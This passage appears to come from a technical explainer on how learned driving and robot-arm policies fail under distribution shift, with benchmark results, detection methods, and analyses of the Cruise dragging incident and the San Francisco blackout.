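*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a simulator that many research groups use for both training and testing. One route in each pair has a standard CARLA situation, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The other has the same location, traffic and destination, with one unfamiliar change, such as a deer in place of the pedestrian. A sharp bend or heavy traffic makes both routes harder, so the difference between a driving system's scores on the two routes mostly reflects the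 change.

All seven learned driving models did worse on the changed routes. On average, they lost 22.8 percent of their original success rate.

| Model | What it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
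| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

PlanT 2.0 did best on the familiar routes but lost the most in new situations. It gets the exact position of every object from the simulator, so its failures can't come from misreading camera images. Newer models do better on standard tests. For example, *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raised SimLingo's success rate on one CARLA benchmark from 67.3 to 76.2 percent. But PlanT's results show that a higher score in familiar situations doesn't guarantee a smaller drop in new ones.

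A hand-written driving program with access to the simulator's data fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 percent. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new situations, so this result shows that the changed routes are drivable, not that hand-written rules cope better with surprises.

The size of the drop depended heavily on the type of change. The next table shows scores for the four models that did best on familiar routes. The score combines the success rate with a measure of driving quality.

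| What the change requires | Example | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of behaviour | Stopping because the whole road is blocked | 53.6% |
| Steering round something unfamiliar | A construction site without its usual warning sign | 33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for something unfamiliar | An animal in place of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| No reaction | A construction site in the next lane | Small |

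When a wall blocked the road, all four models' scores fell from nearly perfect to zero. Most of the walls had a photograph of a road printed on them, which might fool a camera, but TransFuser++ also has a laser scanner and still drove into them. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo hit someone in 87 percent of cases. SimLingo describes its driving in words, and it often described following a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

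The construction-site results suggest that both models had learned to change lanes when particular objects appear, without checking whether the lane is free. This is the same kind of error as braking for the brake light on the dashboard. PlanT's score fell from 100 to 0 when the traffic cones were missing and only the large warning sign remained. TransFuser++ scored only 33 with the full site and 0 without the sign. PlanT also swerved around a mailbox that wasn't in its way, apparently because it stood where a cone might.

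CARLA's graphics and traffic are simplified, so these percentages don't predict failure rates on real roads.

### Several changes at once

A real trip can combine night, rain and an unfamiliar city. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) varied five factors separately and together in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. They counted a test as a success if the car completed 200 steps (less than seven seconds) without a failure.

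Moving from country roads to city streets lowered success by 31 percent on average, and so did moving from day to night. Replacing the other cars with animals lowered it by 10 percent, and rain lowered it by 7 percent. The drop from a change of season ranged from 10 percent (summer to autumn) to 85 percent (autumn to spring).

Testing each factor separately would have overestimated the loss from one combination and underestimated it from another. City streets and darkness each removed 31 percent of successes, so if their effects were independent, 48 percent (0.69 × 0.69) would remain with both. In fact 71 percent remained, slightly more than with either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes the edges of the road easier to see. In contrast, changing both the season from spring to summer and the time from day to night removed 81 percent of successes, more than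 the separate losses would predict.

The choice of network mattered more than anything else tested. A small vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, succeeded in 63 percent of tests when one factor changed and 49 percent when three did. A convolutional network, an older design, succeeded in 41 and 39 percent. Policies using visual features from large networks already trained on internet images succeeded in 82 to 90 percent of tests, whether one, two or three factors changed.

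The most successful of these took about 2.4 seconds to process each image, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 33 metres. Another, built on a network called DINO, averaged 84 percent and needed only about 40 milliseconds per image, so most of the benefit is available at a usable processing speed.

Mallak and Maalouf also report that going from 5 to 14 recorded drives raised average success by 11.8 percentage points. But the 5 drives were in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets were summer drives, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4 to 57.2 percent. Variety could help more than quantity. Adding nighttime country drives to the training data raised one policy's success on daytime city streets from 60.6 to 70.1 percent, and lowered its success in the original conditions only from 100 to 98.3 percent.

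Giving the transformer the last 16 images instead of one lowered its average from 57 to 49 percent. In earlier experiments, extra information about the past similarly hurt driving systems trained by imitation.

### Does the plan respond to the pedestrian?

A car may pass a pedestrian safely because it saw them, or because it was never going to drive that far. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, separated these cases by editing real images from 246 scenes in Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. They gave six publicly released driving policies three versions of each scene: the original, one with the pedestrian removed, and one darkened to look like night. Each policy returned a planned path for the next 2.5 seconds, which gives two measurements:

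F = average distance between the plans with and without the pedestrian

I = average distance between the plans for the original and darkened images

A policy that responds more to the pedestrian than to the lighting should have F much larger than I. F exceeded I in only 4 to 23 percent of scenes, depending on the policy.

That result alone doesn't show that the policies are badly flawed, because the car was standing still in most of the recordings and had no need to react. Yang and colleagues also ran the policies with the car's speed input set to 4 or 8 metres per second. They selected the cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian in view came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Putting the pedestrian in view shifted the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these 787 cases, or 1.9 percent.

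The half-metre threshold could exclude smaller adjustments, but the median gain in clearance was at most 3 centimetres for every policy. The invented speeds may also have affected the results, because those speeds didn't match the recordings. But at the recorded speeds, only 1 of 53 such cases counted as avoidance, about the same rate as at the invented speeds.

A more serious limitation is that the policies never drove, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would hit a pedestrian. It shows only that they plan badly around pedestrians at a given moment. A car makes a new plan many times a second, so it might still brake as it gets closer to the pedestrian.

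Whether darkness is irrelevant is also debatable, since a careful driver might slow down at night. But on a second set of images, three of the six policies planned to drive 12 to 37 percent faster, and closer to the pedestrian, after the images were darkened.

### Robot arms and humanoids

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. These models are often tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, and the best succeed more than 95 percent of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks except for tiny differences in where the objects start.

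*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of these tasks one at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of the ten models it tested.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
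| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

Moving the camera or the arm hurts performance most because it changes which movement is right for a given image. Some of the changes were large, such as placing the camera up to twice as far away as in training. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped because it moves with the arm and keeps a similar view of the object. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8 percent of the time after the main camera moved.

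Other tests suggest that rewording instructions had little effect because the models often ignored them. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks when Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup, the models almost always failed, and often still reached for the soup. Zhou and colleagues saw an arm reach for a bottle of salad dressing after they had removed it from the scene, and carry out its usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. Two models always failed when an object was moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units.

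Fei and colleagues also tested changes in pairs. Suppose a robot keeps 80 percent of its successes under one change and 70 percent under another. If the effects were independent, it would keep 56 percent under both. The robots consistently did worse than this rule predicts, unlike the cars in the driving tests that combined city streets and darkness.

Models have improved since then, but unevenly. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists an overall LIBERO-Plus score of 84.6 percent for π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, but the paper's own model fell to 9.8 percent when the camera moved. The system in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 96.2 percent of tests with a new starting pose, but in only 60.9 percent with a moved camera and 58.4 percent with a new layout. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model with 96.75 percent success on LIBERO scored 80.03 percent on LIBERO-Plus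 without further training.

The severity of a change matters as well as its type. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests each change at three levels of severity. As the camera moved further from its usual position, the success rate of Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 fell from 63 to 46 and then 29 percent. The success rate also fell from 59.5 to 16.5 percent as errors in the measured position of the gripper grew, but adding more distracting objects did not lower it.

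Robots have nevertheless begun to do useful work in factories. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo 2, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, picked metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays. It worked on active production lines in Hungary and Germany and succeeded 96 percent of the time. Jeff Cardenas, who heads the company that makes the robot, said that the models improved greatly during a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory.

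This is better evidence about real work than a simulated kitchen can provide, but the engineers knew the task and could prepare the robot for it, whereas the LIBERO-Plus tests changed the conditions without warning. A robot that is reliable at a task it has practised can still fail if someone moves its camera.

### More varied training data

The most direct remedy is to train on the conditions that cause failures, though more examples may not be enough. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes and used them to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. The rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent with a new starting pose.

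The same automated system generated the extra demonstrations and the test variations. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens when engineers anticipate a change correctly than when they overlook one.

Domain randomisation takes this idea further. Before each training run in the simulator, a program picks the textures, lighting, camera position and perhaps friction at random. If ξ stands for one set of these choices and R(θ, ξ) is the error of a policy with adjustable numbers θ, training lowers

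the average of R(θ, ξ) over random choices of ξ.

If table colours and shadows keep changing during simulated training, a policy can't rely on any particular one. The range of variation has to include real conditions, so that reality looks like one more random version of the simulation, but the simulated images need not be realistic. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on simulated images with random textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A wider range covers more conditions, but it can also make the task harder to learn and the policy overly cautious.

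Engineers can sometimes design a system around what stays the same across conditions instead of generating every variation. The system in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses an arm's movements in a local frame that depends on what the system observes, instead of in fixed coordinates. On LIBERO-Plus, it improved most when the camera or the starting pose changed, reaching 69.7 and 66.0 percent respectively. Similarly, the Stanford helicopter could fly upside down because its model described forces relative to the helicopter's body.

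### Simulated rare events

Some conditions are too rare or dangerous for companies to collect much data on them. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says that its cars have driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places like upstate New York and Michigan. Waymo also practises losing grip on ice at closed test tracks, and uses simulation for events such as the snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025, which it calls a once-in-100-years event. The company gives no figures for how much each of these helps.

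Programmers used to build such scenes by hand. A learned world model can generate them instead. It is a network trained on recordings to predict what the sensors would show after a given action. Engineers start from a real recording, add snow or a fallen tree, and let the policy drive. The world model simulates the result of each action, so the policy can learn from its mistakes without hitting anyone.

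According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Google has used a general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, to turn a recorded scene into a detailed virtual copy and generate thousands of simulated trials from it. Engineers combine these trials with real demonstrations. The 96 percent success rate in the factories reflects all of the robot's training, so it doesn't show how much the simulated trials contributed.

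Simulation of this kind relies on the model predicting consequences correctly in conditions for which it has little data. At 30 miles per hour, a car needs about 30 metres to brake on packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, and about 90 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. If the world model renders ice realistically but gives it the grip of snow, the policy will learn to brake about 60 metres too late.

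### Training for the worst mix

Ordinary training lowers the average error on the training mix, so it can accept many errors in a rare condition. Distributionally robust training prepares for a set Q of possible mixes and looks for the policy whose worst result is best:

minimise over θ the maximum, over q in Q, of the average of ℓ(h(x), y) over q.

Here h is the system with adjustable numbers θ, and ℓ is the loss, as before. In practice, training alternates between finding the mix on which the current system does worst and improving the system on that mix.

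Network A, from the earlier day and night example, makes errors on 1 percent of day images and 12 percent of night images, and night is 5 percent of the training mix. A hypothetical network B makes errors on 2 percent of day images and 5 percent of night images. On the training mix, A's error rate is 1.55 percent and B's is 2.15 percent, so ordinary training selects A. If Q contains every mix of day and night, the worst case for both networks is night alone, so robust training selects B. For the taxi company that drives half its miles at night, B would cut the error rate from 6.5 to 3.5 percent.

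Engineers can also define Q without naming the conditions in advance, by letting it contain every distribution in which no image is more than, say, ten times as common as in training. The worst distribution then puts all its weight on the tenth of the images with the highest loss. For network A this gives an error rate of 10 × 1.55, or 15.5 percent, which is higher than its error rate when driving only at night. A large Q can therefore make a system guard against mixes that will never occur. It still can't prepare the system for snow if the training data contain none, because then no distribution in Q contains snow either.

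Large networks can often fit every training image, including the ones taken at night. The average and worst-case training errors are then both close to zero, so robust training changes nothing. Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019 that robust training works much better with stronger limits on how closely a network may fit its training data. With those limits, accuracy on the worst group improved by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task. None of the tasks involved driving, and the groups were all present in the training data.

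### Adapting during use

The methods so far require engineers to anticipate the new conditions in some way. A system that keeps learning after deployment can instead respond to whatever it meets. Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, tested this on a model car, a tenth of normal size, that follows a line on the floor. They first trained its policy to copy human drivers. While the car drove, they then did the following at every step:

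1. The car acts and receives a reward r, which is higher if it stays close to the line and steers smoothly.
2. A second network, called the critic, estimates the future reward from the old situation, v, and from the new one, v′.
3. The computer calculates the surprise δ = r + γv′ − v, where γ discounts later rewards.
4. If δ is positive, the computer adjusts the policy to make its recent actions more likely. If δ is negative, it makes them less likely.

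After about three laps, Lemmel and colleagues shifted the steering by 0.1 radians, or nearly 6 degrees. In one of three runs, sunlight also entered the room.

| Change | Reward per lap before | First full lap after | Best lap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1,901 | −4,854 | −1,708 |
| Steering | 2,418 | −2,376 | −1,064 |
| Steering and sunlight | 1,779 | −1,307 | −938 |

The car regained 47, 27 and 12 percent of the reward it had lost, which doesn't support Lemmel and colleagues' description of the recovered rewards as comparable to the initial ones. The method did better in simulation, where two of the three types of network ended with a higher average reward than before the shift, though the results varied greatly between runs.

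This kind of adaptation works only if the change lasts long enough to learn from, the system can measure its own success in use, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. The model car worked out its position from a map of the room, and a person steered it back whenever it strayed too far. At 36 kilometres per hour, a full-size car with the same steering fault would drift about 1.8 metres sideways in the first second if nothing corrected it, enough to leave its lane.

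It is safer to collect data in the new conditions and adapt the system before it goes to work, as the engineers did with the factory humanoid. Google DeepMind (2026) says that a smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. Adapting in advance works for a factory or a planned move to a new city, but it doesn't help with a sudden change on the road.

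### What test miles can prove

Whichever methods a company uses, it eventually has to show that the result is safe. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a particular kind of crash. If the true rate is λ crashes per mile, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−λn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Waymo's post put its total at over 100 million miles without a human driver. For a fleet with no fatal crashes in 100 million miles, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 3 per 100 million miles. The US average for human drivers is about 1.3, so even that record wouldn't show that the fleet was safer than human drivers.

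To bring the bound down to 1.3, the fleet would need to drive 3/1.3 × 100 million, or about 230 million, miles without a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, arrived at 275 million in 2016, using the lower death rate at the time. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 365 million miles. Even a fleet whose true rate was half the human average would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 230 million miles without a fatal crash.

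The calculation also assumes that all the miles come from the same software in the same mix of conditions. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need more than a year to reach 230 million, and its software would probably be updated many times before then. Strictly, the count should restart after each update, because the old miles don't rule out a new fault. Restarting is too pessimistic for a small change, but the update that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses shows that old miles can't be trusted completely.

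A new city changes the conditions instead. Suppose that 0.1 percent of the 230 million miles were in snow, which is 230,000 miles, and that the company expands to a city where snow accounts for 10 percent. In the worst case consistent with the clean record, all the danger is in snow, where the rate could be as high as 3 per 230,000 miles. The upper bound for the new city is then

0.1 × 3/230,000 ≈ 130 per 100 million miles.

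This is 100 times the old bound, because snow is 100 times as common in the new city. That ratio is the importance weight for snow. If the original miles had included no snow, the record would set no bound on the rate in the new city.

The true rate is probably far lower than this worst case, but a company needs other evidence to show that. It can test the new condition directly on a closed track or in simulation, or count injuries and near misses, which happen often enough to measure sooner. Some findings carry over between cities better than others. Yang and colleagues examined driving policies on images from Boston and wrote down seven predictions before analysing images from Singapore. The policies ranked in roughly the same order on two of the measures, but only 60 percent of the individual scores stayed within the range estimated in Boston.

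## Can a machine recognise an unfamiliar situation and respond safely?

Engineers can't train a car or robot for every condition it will meet, but they can add software that monitors for problems and overrides the learned policy. This software must recognise inputs unlike the training data, predict whether the system will fail on them, and choose a response that reduces the risk.

A machine can recognise an unfamiliar situation but fail to predict whether it will make a mistake, or predict the mistake but fail to respond safely. A bright pink delivery van may be unlike anything in a car's training data, yet the car can follow it without difficulty. A car can also fail on something it has met before. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that a network never learns because its engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score. A detector that looks only for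 novelty may miss this kind of failure. A car that correctly predicts its own failure still has to respond, and even stopping can cause harm.

### How detectors score an input

Most detectors reduce each input to a number and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

| Detector | How it computes the score |
|---|---|
| Output confidence | Subtract the network's highest probability for any answer from 1 |
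| Ensemble disagreement | Train several networks from different random starting values and measure how much their outputs differ |
| Feature distance | Take the values in an inner layer of the network and measure how far they are from those of training inputs |
| Reconstruction error | Train a second network to compress and rebuild training inputs, then compare a new input with its rebuilt copy |
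| Gradient size | Measure how sharply the loss would change if the network's inner values changed slightly |
| Vision-language check | Give camera images and a description of the task to a model that handles pictures and text, and ask whether the task is going well |

A network's confidence score takes no extra computation, but it is often high on inputs unlike the training data. The members of an ensemble learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. Feature distance fails if the network has learned to ignore whatever is new. For example, if its training never required it to distinguish ice from wet tarmac, it may produce nearly the same features for both. Reconstruction error can be high because a scene is complex rather than new, so a busy but familiar street may score higher than an empty, icy road. Vision-language models can detect that a robot has picked up the wrong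 object, but *RAFAIL* (2026) notes that running one continuously adds substantial computation.

### A test on unfamiliar traffic

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, tested a gradient score on trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting where other road users will go. A large forecasting error would be an obvious warning, but a car can't measure the error until it is too late. Their method makes the network forecast something that has already happened:

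1. Split the last few seconds of a vehicle's path into an earlier and a later half.
2. Use the earlier half to forecast the later one, with an extra output network trained for this purpose.
3. Compute the loss L, which is high if the forecast gave little probability to the path that the vehicle actually took.
4. Compute the gradient of L with respect to h, the values that enter the extra network's last layer. The score is the gradient's length, S = ‖∂L/∂h‖.

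The original prediction network stays the same, and in simulator tests the score took only 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute.

A simplified example suggests why the gradient might work better than the loss. If a network forecasts a position along a line with a stated uncertainty of σ metres and misses by e metres, the loss is ½(e/σ)² + ln σ, apart from a constant. The gradient of the loss with respect to the forecast position has size e/σ². At a familiar but chaotic junction, with e = 4 and σ = 4, the loss is 1.89 and the gradient is 0.25. In an unfamiliar scene where the network is confident and wrong, with e = 1 and σ = 0.5, the loss is only 1.31 but the gradient is 4.

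De Vita and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would give 50 percent. They first used the Shifts dataset, whose test recordings include two cities (Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv) and several kinds of weather missing from the training data. The gradient score reached 71.0 percent. The best earlier method, which models how training examples are spread across the network's features, reached 56.8 percent. Ensembles of five networks (50.9 and 52.1 percent), reconstruction error (50.0 percent) and the loss L (51.0 percent) were all close to guessing.

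In a second test, they removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data of another dataset, Argoverse, and treated the missing behaviour as unfamiliar. The AUROC was between 70.3 and 79.2 percent. But the unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern in Shifts. De Vita and colleagues suspect that removing so much data disrupted the training. Without examples of the new situation, an engineer wouldn't know whether a high or a low score was the warning.

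The results were much better in a simple driving simulator, where the team compared 1,000 safe drives with 1,000 that ended in a collision. One second before impact, the gradient score had an AUROC of 96.1 percent at intersections and 95.8 percent at roundabouts, against 64.3 and 85.1 percent for reconstruction error. This test is closer to predicting failure than to noticing novelty. One second is also little warning, because a car at 30 miles per hour travels 13 metres in that time, about its braking distance on a dry road.

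### Why most alarms are false

The AUROC alone doesn't determine how many false alarms a detector will raise. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 71 percent that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar scenes will also flag about 81 percent of familiar ones. Under the same conditions, a detector with an AUROC of 96.1 percent will flag about 20 percent of familiar scenes, and getting down to 1 percent requires an AUROC of about 99.8 percent.

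Even then, most alarms on the road would be false, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95 percent of novel scenes and flags 1 percent of the others. In a million scenes there are 100 novel ones, of which it catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 familiar scenes. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%,

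or fewer than 1 in 100. If the car checks one scene a second, it raises about 36 false alarms an hour. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

Requiring two detectors to agree would help a lot if their errors were independent. The pair would catch about 90 percent of novel scenes and flag only 0.01 percent of familiar ones, so 47 percent of alarms would come from novel scenes. But two detectors that use the same camera may well both make errors because of the same glare.

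The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common novel scenes are. In a snowstorm, half of all scenes might be novel, and 99 percent of the original detector's alarms would then be real. For the same reason, a test with equal numbers of safe drives and collisions makes a detector look much more dependable than it would be in ordinary traffic.

Hodge and colleagues recommend setting numerical targets for detections and false alarms at the start of development. The right targets depend on what the car does after an alarm. Slowing slightly 36 times an hour would annoy passengers, but braking hard that often would be dangerous. NHTSA examined hard braking by cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, and found that the cars had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these involved vulnerable road users, such as cyclists or pedestrians, and caused injuries. Uber had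 added its one-second delay to avoid this kind of braking.

### Predicting failure on real robots

For a robot with a definite task, engineers can try to predict failure directly. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the internal features of a vision-language-action model, recorded during successful and failed attempts. The detector estimates the likelihood of failure as a single number, so the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help in time. It outperformed earlier detectors in simulation and on real robots, including on tasks it had not been trained on.

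It is hard to anticipate failures or collect examples of them, so Shah, Ambrus and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained their detector only on successful runs. It flags anything sufficiently different from those runs as a likely failure. They report that it was faster and more accurate than earlier detectors. However, it can raise a false alarm when a robot succeeds in an unusual way.

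*RAFAIL* also learns from successes, but it looks separately at the relationships that matter for a task, such as the position of a gripper relative to a cup. A vision-language model marks these relationships in recorded demonstrations beforehand, so the robot doesn't have to run that model while it works. In three tasks on real robots, the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successes it lets pass.

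That is a clear improvement, but probably not enough for a robot that rarely fails. If both rates were 73.4 percent and the robot succeeded in 95 of 100 attempts, the detector would catch about 4 of the 5 failures but also interrupt about 25 of the 95 successes.

Engineers set the alarm threshold in many of these systems by conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits false alarms. In a simple version, they record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and use the 95th as the threshold. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

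This guarantee doesn't limit the number of missed failures, and it holds only if conditions stay the same. *Foresight* (2026), which detects failures with a model that predicts the results of a robot's actions, lists this dependence among its limitations. If a robot is moved to a new kitchen, its policy and its failure detector may therefore both be unreliable. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make the detector more robust by training and calibrating it on deliberately altered scenes.

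### What to do after an alarm

A company can avoid some alarms by keeping its cars inside their operational design domain. A map and a clock are enough to establish that a car is on a freeway or that it is 2 a.m., so limits on roads and hours don't need a learned detector. Regulators can also narrow the domain, as California did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. But other limits, such as a rule against entering construction zones, work only if the car can recognise when they apply.

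If a car is already in trouble, it can make a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that another action might be safer.

The car can also ask a person for help. At Waymo, the remote operator advises the car on the safest action but doesn't take control, and the car then typically proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A poor connection therefore can't directly cause a steering error. But the car has to ask in time, wait somewhere safe and get the right answer, which didn't happen at the school bus in Austin.

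### Pulling over with a person under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked too late, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that its software chose whether to pull over or stay still based on the type of collision, including the location and apparent severity of the impact. Cruise (2024) later filed an investigation report with California's utilities regulator that included an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The firm found that the software had the wrong position for the pedestrian and so mistook the collision for a side impact, which led it to pull over instead of making an emergency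 stop.

The software had also classified her only intermittently as a pedestrian, but Exponent concluded that this didn't affect what the car did after the collision. The software treated a collision with anything other than a vehicle as a collision with a pedestrian. It needed to locate her, so a better detector for unfamiliar objects would not have been enough. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't track them.

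A much simpler check stopped the car when its wheel sensors recorded one wheel turning differently from the others. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check worked even though it couldn't identify the cause of the mismatch.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a short wait for their help would have been justified even if the car blocked traffic. A rough calculation supports this. If staying in the lane creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury, and moving with someone under the car is almost certain to cause one, then pulling over is safer only if the chance that someone is under the car is less than about 1 in 10,000. Software probably couldn't be that sure just after hitting something it couldn't identify.

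Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. Koopman is more critical of the car's behaviour before the collision. By Exponent's own calculation, the car could have avoided hitting her if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

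Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay still in the same situation. It had estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, that is once every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

### Waiting for help in a blackout

Koopman suggests that Cruise's design may have been a response to criticism that its cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo had the same problem on a much larger scale on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

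The cars could recognise the dark traffic lights. Waymo designs them to treat such an intersection as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car would sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and wait for the answer. From about 5 p.m. there were far more requests than usual and the answers came late. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

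Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary traffic, and Waymo says it can't be certain whether a car really needed help without reviewing each stop. The number of cars stuck because of dark signals is therefore unknown.

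Asking for confirmation is reasonable when one car meets one broken light, but it works only if few cars ask at once. Suppose ten assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get a quick answer, but at 25 the queue grows by 5 every minute. After half an hour, a car that asks for help has 150 others ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes. The blackout was a distributional shift for the help system, even though the cars could handle most of the individual intersections.

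San Francisco's emergency department called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo's representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a later city hearing, officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its disabled cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

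NHTSA had earlier reviewed cases in which Cruise cars became stuck and found no crashes or injuries among them. It concluded that the risk depends heavily on where a car stops. The review offers some reassurance about collisions, but a stuck car can also harm a patient elsewhere by delaying an ambulance.

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests for help there, and an alert warns staff when requests rise suddenly. The alert could also help if something other than a blackout caused a surge in requests about unlit traffic lights, but other kinds of gridlock need different remedies. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

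### Machines that can't pull over

A car can stop and wait while someone works out what to do, even if it stops in a bad place, but a helicopter in the air needs constant corrections just to hover. If it tilts by 10 degrees while keeping its height and nothing corrects the tilt, it accelerates sideways at about 1.7 metres per second squared. After three seconds it has moved nearly 8 metres and is travelling at more than 5 metres per second.

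A helicopter can come to a stable stop only on the ground, and it has to find a clear place to land and fly there. So a warning that the learned policy is unreliable helps only if someone or something else can fly the helicopter. When clouds hid the Stanford helicopter from its ground camera, a person took over. An automatic backup would have to cope with the conditions that the policy could not handle, such as a strong gust, and it would not help if it relied on a sensor that had failed.

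Engineers can prepare for particular emergencies, as the Stanford group did with its engine-off landings. But a remote assistant who has to connect first may be too late. Cruise's staff connected to their car within five seconds, while a helicopter that lost all lift at 100 metres would hit the ground in about four and a half seconds.

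## How can one tell whether shift or a wrong objective caused a failure?

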